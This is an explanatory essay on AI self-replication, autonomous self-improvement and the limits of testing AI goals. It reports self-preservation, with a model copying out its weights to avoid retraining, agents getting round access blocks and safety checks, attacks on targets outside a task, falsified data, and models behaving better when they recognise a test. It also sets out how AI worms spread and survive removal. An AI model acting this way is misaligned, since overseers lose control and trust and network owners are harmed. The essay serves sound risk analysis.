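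The researchers made the task easier in several ways. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection, and the website stored a login to the machine, which real websites rarely do. The agent also knew where its target was, and the target had the right chips and enough disk space. But the agent had to work out on its own what the flaw was and how to move the model. In some runs it found that the weights were publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded them, although nobody had suggested this.

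### A worm that runs its own model

An ordinary computer worm attacks in a fixed way, so people can stop it by repairing the flaw it uses. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow built a prototype that plans its attack on each machine it reaches (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It uses an open-weight model small enough to run on one powerful graphics chip. The worm runs the model on machines it has captured, so no AI company can cut it off.

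Most machines on a network cannot run such a model. The researchers explain on the cleverhans site that weaker machines send their questions to captured machines with graphics chips. A copy on a weak machine is only partly independent, because it would lose its ability to reason if people shut down every machine that answers its questions.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It reached up to seven generations. It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

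In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark gives the worm's success rate at each step. It found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it about 53 per cent of the time, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of cases. Multiplied together, these rates give an attack about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at every step. The worm still reached 62 per cent of the network because when a machine resisted one copy, another copy could attack it again and might try a different approach.

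Guan and colleagues gave their agent more help than Palisade did. They supplied tools for exploring the network, gaining access and copying, and divided the model's reasoning into small steps, each with its own instructions. They also deliberately made the network vulnerable, and did not try to make the worm hard to detect. So the 37 per cent figure does not show what a general agent could do on a company's real network.

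### Television boxes

On 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published tests on much cheaper hardware. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* describes three of the tests, including one in which 15 linked Android television boxes ran an open-weight model with 26 billion weights. An Israeli report, ynet's *כמו וירוס*, says each box costs about $55 and the model produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take more than half an hour to write.

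In another test, a small model with 9 billion weights set up an AI on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, from small circuit boards to desktop computers. Letting copies inherit notes on earlier failures raised the success rate from 45 per cent in the first generation to 84 per cent in later ones, according to a Ukrainian report, РБК-Україна's *ШІ навчився самостійно поширюватися*.

The last test covered the whole cycle on a simulated network of eight computers. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five tries and to seven in the other, while the other models failed almost every time. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. It also reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could complete the cycle, while models with fewer than 30 billion weights could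 do the individual steps but struggled to combine them.

So the models that could run on television boxes could not reliably complete the cycle, and the model that completed it was too large to run on them. Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Their forecast is about what small models will be able to do, so it could come true in a laboratory without any AI getting loose. Zhou and Freeman also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* on 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still described such a replicator as a future danger, and one less new than it seemed.

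The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the estimate of how far an AI worm could spread is based on one type of gadget and one past botnet, Kimwolf. A botnet is a network of devices that criminals have hijacked, and Kimwolf had more than two million at its peak. If every 15 devices ran one copy of a model, that would be about 133,000 copies. A single copy would reach that number after about 17 doublings, or roughly four months at one doubling a week. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the research unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it.

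### When a population grows

An AI that can copy itself will not necessarily spread. Its population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. Call this average *R*:

*R* = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

At the prototype's success rate of 37 per cent, a copy needs about 2.7 attempts on average to reproduce once. If people remove each copy after two attempts, it makes 0.74 new copies on average (*R* = 0.74), and the population shrinks by about a quarter each generation. If they remove it after three, *R* is 1.11 and the population grows by about a tenth each generation.

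Even then, a line started by a single copy would die out 72 per cent of the time. The first copy has a 25 per cent chance of failing in all three of its attempts, and its few offspring may fail too. But if ten people each released one copy, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one line survived. Growth would also slow as the worm used up its targets. If copies wasted attempts on machines it already controlled, an *R* of 1.11 would fall to 1 once the worm controlled about a tenth of the vulnerable machines.

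In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, described rogue replication as a distinct threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Both abilities raise *R*, because more resources let an agent attempt more copies at once and evading shutdown gives it more time to try. METR's definition does not require an agent to break into anything. An agent could rent machines instead of exploiting a security flaw, but every copy would then have to earn enough to cover its rent.

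How quickly people remove the copies can matter as much as how quickly the copies spread. NDTV quotes Zhou and Freeman's figures for Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92 per cent of infections were gone after 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody told the customers. If an infection has the same chance of ending each day, it would last about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notice.

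Zhou and Freeman expect an AI of this kind to double within days. If nobody interfered and it doubled every seven days, each copy would make about 0.1 new copies a day, so it would have to last about ten days to replace itself. The table applies the Mirai figures to this case and to a faster one.

| Doubling time if nobody interferes | *R* if nobody tells customers | *R* with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
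| 3 days | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 7 days | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Quarantine alone would stop the slower replicator but not the faster one. However, the calculation treats each device as a separate copy, and a copy spread over 15 television boxes would be more fragile. Under quarantine, it would lose its first box after about nine hours on average, so if it needed all 15, it would have to keep spares or constantly find new ones.

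*R* can also change from one generation to the next. Inherited notes raised the success rate of installation from 45 to 84 per cent. If every other step stayed the same, that improvement would raise an *R* of 0.6 to 1.12, and a shrinking population would start to grow even though the model's weights had not changed.

The weights can also change during copying. In an experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a program, and a controlled environment runs it. The program loads the model's weights, changes them and saves the result as the offspring. If the program does not run or saves no model, that lineage ends. Offspring inherit changes to the weights but not errors in the program, because each offspring writes a new program. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests, by contrast, copied their weights unchanged.

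### How far the tests resemble the real world

Security experts mostly object that the targets were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected the results to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

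Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, partly support this criticism. They studied destructive worms made by people and concluded that the main obstacle is finding a flaw that affects widely used software, gives extensive control and can be exploited without a mistake by the user. In many cases they consider this at least ten times as hard as the other tasks. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused perhaps $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017, relied on flaws that the US National Security Agency had found and somebody else had leaked. A test that plants a simple flaw therefore leaves out most of what makes a major worm difficult to create.

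That obstacle may be getting smaller. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at exploiting flaws. The median expert expected AI to help moderately skilled hackers find such flaws by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. However, they had only about 20 respondents, and when they wrote, no version of Mythos without safeguards was publicly available. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems, but not that they can set up copies of themselves there.

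A slow replicator could also spread through less serious security flaws than WannaCry needed. It might search among millions of owners for the few careless ones, and many household devices are poorly protected. According to NDTV, Zhou and Freeman suggest that manufacturers use safer default settings, and they note that British rules no longer allow default passwords on such devices. Safer defaults would also leave fewer targets for ordinary worms, so they would be worth adopting even if no AI replicator ever appeared.

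Moving a model can also be conspicuous. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, which would take 26 hours to send at ten megabits a second. On a gigabit-a-second link between data centres, the transfer would take 16 minutes and might look like normal business, since AI companies move such files all the time. Palisade's agents also used several methods to transfer the model, so defenders had no single pattern to look for. But in a home, a television box that suddenly sent many gigabytes to other devices would stand out to an internet provider that was paying attention.

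Air and colleagues estimate that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, an agent could make 240 attempts in ten days. If only 6 per cent succeeded, it would still produce about 14 copies, provided it never ran out of suitable targets, so a low success rate would not be enough to stop it.

But few servers on the internet have graphics chips that can run such a model, and fewer still also have a flaw the agent can exploit. If only one server in a thousand had both, the same agent would need nearly 17,000 attempts for each copy, though it could rule out many servers quickly. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this at scale.

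The critics are probably right that these systems would do much worse against real defences today. Their objection that hardware is scarce is the most likely to weaken with time, since smaller models are becoming more capable. Qwen3.5-35B made no working copies of itself in 25 runs, but its successor, with the same number of weights, did so in 4 of 31. Either model needs only one chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. The prototype worm shows another way around the shortage, since one machine with a good chip can serve many that lack one.

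Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies even as AI systems got better at it. Anthropic at first listed it as a reason to apply stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that did not by itself require them, and in 2026 it removed it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category. Under either policy, improvement in this ability alone would not delay a new model. This would make sense if the companies thought that copying was dangerous only in combination with other abilities.

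### Copying without instructions

In all the tests of breaking in and copying, people gave the agent its goal. There is less evidence that AI systems would try to copy themselves without being told to, and most of it comes from situations that researchers designed to elicit this behavior.

Air and colleagues describe an experiment from the end of 2024 in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. In another study from the same month, several leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. These results fit Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its goals. The behaviour also seems to depend heavily on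 the situation, since it almost disappeared in the control group.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models had become much better at the necessary tasks. Its tests differed from those behind the Shanghai result, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Starting extra copies of itself can help a model keep a busy service running, but usually doesn't help it answer questions about chemistry. Copying may be useful more often to agents that run services for months, so the institute's finding may not apply to them.

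AI agents can also use copying as a tactic in a dispute. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) examines what happens when several agents work in the same place. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three copies of one Claude model that had to translate the same software into a different programming language. Their tasks conflicted, and they released self-replicating programs against one another. The programs copied themselves, not the model, so this was not self-reproduction by an AI, but the agents did resort to self-replicating software during an ordinary office task.

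An AI's propensity to copy itself matters much less when someone releases it deliberately than when it escapes, because the person releasing it can tell it to copy itself. The model may refuse. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of 124 first-hop runs, but its refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the researchers worded the task. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also train it further until it stops refusing.

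## Can AI systems improve and sustain themselves without people?

Copying an AI does not make it more capable, and every copy needs electricity and a working chip. The system in the forum argument would also have to improve without human researchers and obtain its own power and chips.

"Self-improvement" can mean that an agent rewrites the tools around its model, that a model helps a company's researchers build the next one, or that a system builds its successor alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says the company is "not there yet".

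### Agents that change their own software or model

The cheapest way for an agent to improve is to rewrite the software around its model without changing the model itself. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent from a Saudi university that edits its own code and tools, tests the new versions and keeps the ones that work. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, it solved 61.4 per cent of a set of 500 real programming problems, the highest score reported for that model. The gains carried over when the rewritten software ran with the larger GPT-5.

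The Saudi team also found that an agent with a high score may have poor descendants, while a weaker one may start a better line. They therefore judged each agent by how well all its descendants did. Sustained self-improvement may thus take more than each version beating the one before. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), finds that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into use.

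An agent can also replace its model. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that Irregular, a laboratory that tests AI security, observed agents doing this without being told to. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification". By switching, an agent could gain in minutes improvements that took a company months to develop, but it could never do better than the best model it could access, and people would have done the research. The switch might still matter a good deal to the agent's owner, who may have tested only the old model.

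Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes research reported in November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, worked out from a small model's weights that the small model had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a fault in a small language model by changing its weights directly instead of training it as usual, and that model's score on a popular maths test rose sixfold. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so it was not improving a model like itself.

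### Models that help to build the next model

Most measures of how much AI models contribute to research come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

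Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. However, Anthropic acknowledged when it published the ratings that its own models had made them.

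OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, describes such tasks as routine for OpenAI's systems. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

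None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is progressing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it launched in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, but extra code does not make a training run finish sooner. Anthropic has also found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

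Models do best when somebody else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over well to full-sized models.

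The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive track and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

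Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, partly because of poor judgement, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and later models may do better. Still, the people who graded these results had thought hard about the same questions, whereas Anthropic's measure of judgement relied on a model.

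CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two views of using AI to build AI. Some people see the beginning of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see a useful tool, like a spreadsheet that replaces paper. But a useful tool can also be part of a feedback loop. Chip designers have long used computers to design better computers, and no intelligence explosion followed, so whether one happens depends on how strong the loop is.

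### When improvement feeds itself

Machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A better AI contributes more research, but each improvement also takes more research than the last as the easy discoveries run out. Progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement adds more to research than the next one requires.

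Suppose an AI's first point on some scale of ability takes a month of research, and each further point takes 15 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose also that people add no more staff or chips, so any increase in research must come from the AI. The table below shows how many points the AI would gain.

| Extra research from each new point | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
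| 9% | 9 | 6 |
| 15% | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 16 | No limit |

At 9 per cent, the AI improves itself and gets further than it would if its work added nothing, but each point takes about 5 per cent longer than the last, so progress fades. At 20 per cent, each point takes about 4 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many points would fit into 24 months. No real system could do that, because chips and experiments take time, but a modest difference in the percentage can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up.

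Cunningham and colleagues estimate where the threshold lies for today's AI. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the rate at which training methods improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year recently, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. One unit of efficiency, which cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.7, is worth about 6.5 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if one more ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

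To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believe, each of the 16 points added about 9 per cent to productivity. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have taken a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. On these figures AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they expect that the gain per point is rising.

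Two of the estimate's makers call it "very loose" in notes published by METR (2026), and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate assumes that the return to research is 1, but Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. With those values, the threshold would lie between about 8 and 13 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent a point might already be enough. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress, and the threshold is higher.

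Chan and colleagues mainly consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. The pace of progress then depends only on the return to research. Progress slows if the return is below 1, stays at the same pace if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They calculate that if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

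Training time and computing power may well limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Large training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Experiments also need computing power, and Chan and colleagues accept that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but its results are inconclusive.

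AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would make the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and even eliminating the step's computing entirely would only double the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then slows when it is limited by the part AI can't improve. They also consider an acceleration limited to skills that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. In that case, an AI might become very good at training models without getting much better at earning a living or keeping its servers running.

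Forecast timelines are nevertheless quite short. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, does not expect full automation in 2026 but thinks a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably starting with a less advanced model. Cunningham and colleagues quote his estimate of a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will be able to build its successor autonomously.

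### What a running system needs from people

A server host supplies most of what an AI needs, because it buys electricity, cools the machines, replaces broken parts and orders new chips. An AI with money could therefore do without any particular person's permission, as long as some host accepted its payment. It would still depend on people, much as someone in a city depends on farmers without depending on any one farmer.

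Money alone may not be enough to keep an AI running, because an AI generally cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name. It could not sue a hosting company that took its payment and then deleted it. It could hold cryptocurrency without a bank's approval, or find a person or company to sign for it. But whoever signed could keep the money or close the account, which is a serious risk for an AI that runs on a single server.

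This kind of independence would be enough to make an AI hard to stop. An AI that had lost or given up all dealings with people would need more, perhaps because governments had banned anyone from serving it and enforced the ban. The table separates the two situations.

| Need | If some people will trade with it | If nobody will |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Included in the rent | Backup generators typically last hours or days, though solar panels can last for decades |
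| Repair | The host's technicians | Its own robots, or none |
| Chips | Rented or bought | Only those it already has |
| Money | Essential | Useless |
| Legal standing | Helpful, and available through a person or company | No use to it |

An AI that nobody would trade with would find advanced chips especially hard to get. Very few factories make them, and those factories depend on specialised machines, chemicals and gases from many countries. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. An AI could steal a chip design in seconds, but it could not make the chip without most of that industry.

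Robots would have to carry out every step of the supply chain to free an AI from people. If they could make 99 per cent of the necessary parts but not the bearings in their own joints, production would stop when the bearings ran out. A stock of small parts might last for years, giving the AI time to learn to make them, but a factory would be much harder to stockpile.

Forecasts of automated research are a poor guide to when AI could sustain itself without people. Clark's date is for training a successor, which needs no robots. Anthropic expects capable robots soon after fully self-improving AI but gives no year. It also lists chip production and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that might hold AI back. Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An AI might shorten that time considerably, but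 it would presumably need people's factories to build the first robots. Full independence would therefore probably come well after AI can do its own research.

### How long existing machines would last

An AI that could not get new chips might still run for decades. Suppose it controlled 1,000 chips and a reliable supply of solar power, and 10 per cent of the working chips failed each year. About 100 would still work after 22 years and about ten after 44. If the AI's model needed only one chip, the last copy might stop after about 70 years.

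This is too generous, since old chips fail more often than new ones and the fans, pumps and power supplies would probably wear out first. Software can route work around a dead chip, but it can't replace a burnt-out power supply. If half of the remaining machines failed each year, about one of the 1,000 would be left after ten years. An AI might keep most of its machines switched off as spares, but it would still need a person or a robot to plug them in.

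The same failures would interfere with an AI's improvement much sooner than with its survival. With 1,000 working chips and a 10 per cent yearly failure rate, one chip would fail about every three and a half days. A model running on a single chip would rarely be affected. A training run that needed all 1,000 would have to restart from a saved state after each failure, and it would lose about a tenth of its computing power every year. The AI could therefore keep running for many years after it could no longer train a better model.

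An AI without its own electricity supply would last only as long as the human-run supply it depended on. Power stations need fuel and staff, and a grid can fail quickly when supply and demand don't match. An AI that wanted to survive a conflict with people would have reason to prepare its own supply beforehand, but a private solar farm with a warehouse full of chips is fairly easy to notice.

### Whether a free copy could improve

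A copy that escaped from a laboratory would leave most of the laboratory's computing power behind. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, if the copy trained a successor from scratch by the same methods with a tenth of the computing power, the successor would score about 15 ECI points lower, nearly the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a thousandth, it would score 45 points lower. Methods usually improve threefold a year, so making up for each tenfold shortage would take about two years of progress by the whole field.

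An AI that was short of chips could not easily make up for them by thinking more. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level, the computing power of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. An AI with one ten-thousandth of that power could still run hundreds. But those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and most of them would have to wait. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

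However, the copy already has a trained model, and modest changes to it cost far less than training from scratch. The best evidence comes from a study by researchers at six American universities, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The researchers gave an open-weight model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, along with maths problems and graded answers, and disabled the ordinary training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. It ran on a single graphics chip and needed only a few hours, which an independent AI could plausibly afford.

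In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another gained 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show that the gains accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers tested only one family of models, and nobody seems to have repeated the work.

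The graded answers are important to the set-up. A model can check its own work in mathematics or programming because a proof or a program either works or doesn't. An independent AI would also need to measure whether it was getting better at finding customers, choosing hosts or avoiding detection, and those answers might be slow and expensive to get. If it changed its weights to do better at maths, it might become slightly worse at something it had not tested. A free copy could reduce this risk by keeping its old weights and running both versions for a while, if it could pay for two servers.

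The copy could also refine its tools as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, keep notes for its successors as Anthropic's small models did, or rent more computers. Suppose it earned 20 per cent more than its running costs each month and spent the surplus on servers. Its computing power would double in about four months and reach about 80 times the starting amount in two years. Growth at that rate would probably end sooner, when the copy ran out of customers or somebody noticed it. Cunningham and colleagues include the same loop in their model, in which a more capable AI brings in more money and the money buys more chips. AI companies are already in this loop, and they also have investors and a legal right to sign contracts.

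The easiest way for the copy to improve would be to wait for companies to publish better open-weight models, then download each one and switch to it, as Irregular's agents did. Its ability would rise about as fast as the best free model's, with people paying for the research. But it would still depend on people's research, and if companies stopped publishing their models, it would be left with the small repairs it could make itself. For now, the AI systems that contribute most to their successors are also the ones that depend most on their makers, so one that broke away would lose most of its ability to improve.

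## Can a system's goals be known before it is released?

An independent AI would frighten people who did not know its goals, even if it never improved. On the strong reading of premise 3, even its builder could not learn those goals before releasing it. A builder can train a system towards chosen goals, test how it behaves, read its reasoning or try to prove something about its code. In September 2026 OpenAI published unusually detailed results of such checks, less than two months after its agents had broken out of a test.

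### Writing the goals in

The simplest way to know a system's goals would be to choose them. The programmer of an old-fashioned chess engine writes a formula that scores each position, and the engine looks for moves that raise the score. A language model has no such formula, so its developers describe the behaviour they want, show the model many examples and reward the outputs that fit. Training then adjusts billions of weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depends on what the model does, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour.

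Suppose a company trains an agent to keep its accounts and rewards it whenever a supervisor approves the result. If the supervisor notices every mistake, an agent that aims for accurate accounts will behave like one that aims for approval. But supervisors miss some mistakes, so an agent that hides a missing receipt will sometimes win approval that an honest agent would lose by reporting it. Training would then favour the goal of approval, even though the company had asked for accuracy.

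Telling a very intelligent AI to do what its makers meant would not ensure that it did, because it could understand their intentions without caring about them. The makers would have to get it to care before it was intelligent enough to help them do so.

Training can nevertheless change behaviour greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra on many worked examples of the company's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. In tests on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Written rules about when to ask the user for approval reduced Sol's rate to 8.0 per cent and Astra's to 3.0. Training helped more than the rules did, but neither eliminated such outcomes, and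 a low rate of them does not show which goal the model has learned.

### How much clean tests can show

Suppose that a system passes 3,000 tests without doing anything wrong. If it had a probability *p* of failing each test, the chance of this clean record would be:

(1 − *p*)^3,000

A system that fails once in 1,000 tests on average has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it passes all 3,000, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the failure rate after *n* clean tests is probably below 3/*n*.

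A failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks may be too high for an AI that works without supervision and copies itself. An AI that did 100 tasks a day would fail about once every ten days, and 1,000 copies of it would fail about 100 times a day. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the builder would need to run three million tests without a failure.

Small samples can easily miss a rare fault. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsified data.

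The rule of three also applies only to situations like those in the tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the next turn in each. An automated monitor looked for actions that belonged to a broader harmful plan and found none, which suggests they occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 such tasks. But the monitor found none from Sol either, and copies of Sol had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. That attack grew out of very difficult hacking problems, which have little in common with ordinary coding work.

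OpenAI also tested both models in situations that it expected to tempt them.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult hacking problems, with a forbidden shortcut nearby | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| A warning or an "access denied" message at work | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A second model blocks a command as unsafe | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
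| Replayed coding tasks | An action to which a reasonable user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol in every row, but its failure rate ranged from 0 to 19 per cent, so no single figure can describe how often it disobeys. OpenAI acknowledges that finding no failures in one test does not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere.

The wording of a task can affect how a system behaves as much as the situation does. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. In a group of runs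 that the institute expected to be especially revealing, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning but often went beyond them.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing relies on a system behaving the same way after its release, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In the original, real work, the rate was 0.76 per cent.

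Apollo found much higher rates in its six staged settings. In 41.1 per cent of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure rose to 50.6 per cent. Because Apollo had only three days for the work and Astra so often mentioned a possible test, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

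The effect on the rule of three depends on how a model responds. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised 50.6 per cent of 3,000 tests, only about 1,480 would count, and the limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, which is tolerable. If it recognised 99 per cent, only 30 tests would count, and the limit would be about 1 in 10. Researchers can count only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion, so the true share of tests recognised might be well above 50.6 per cent.

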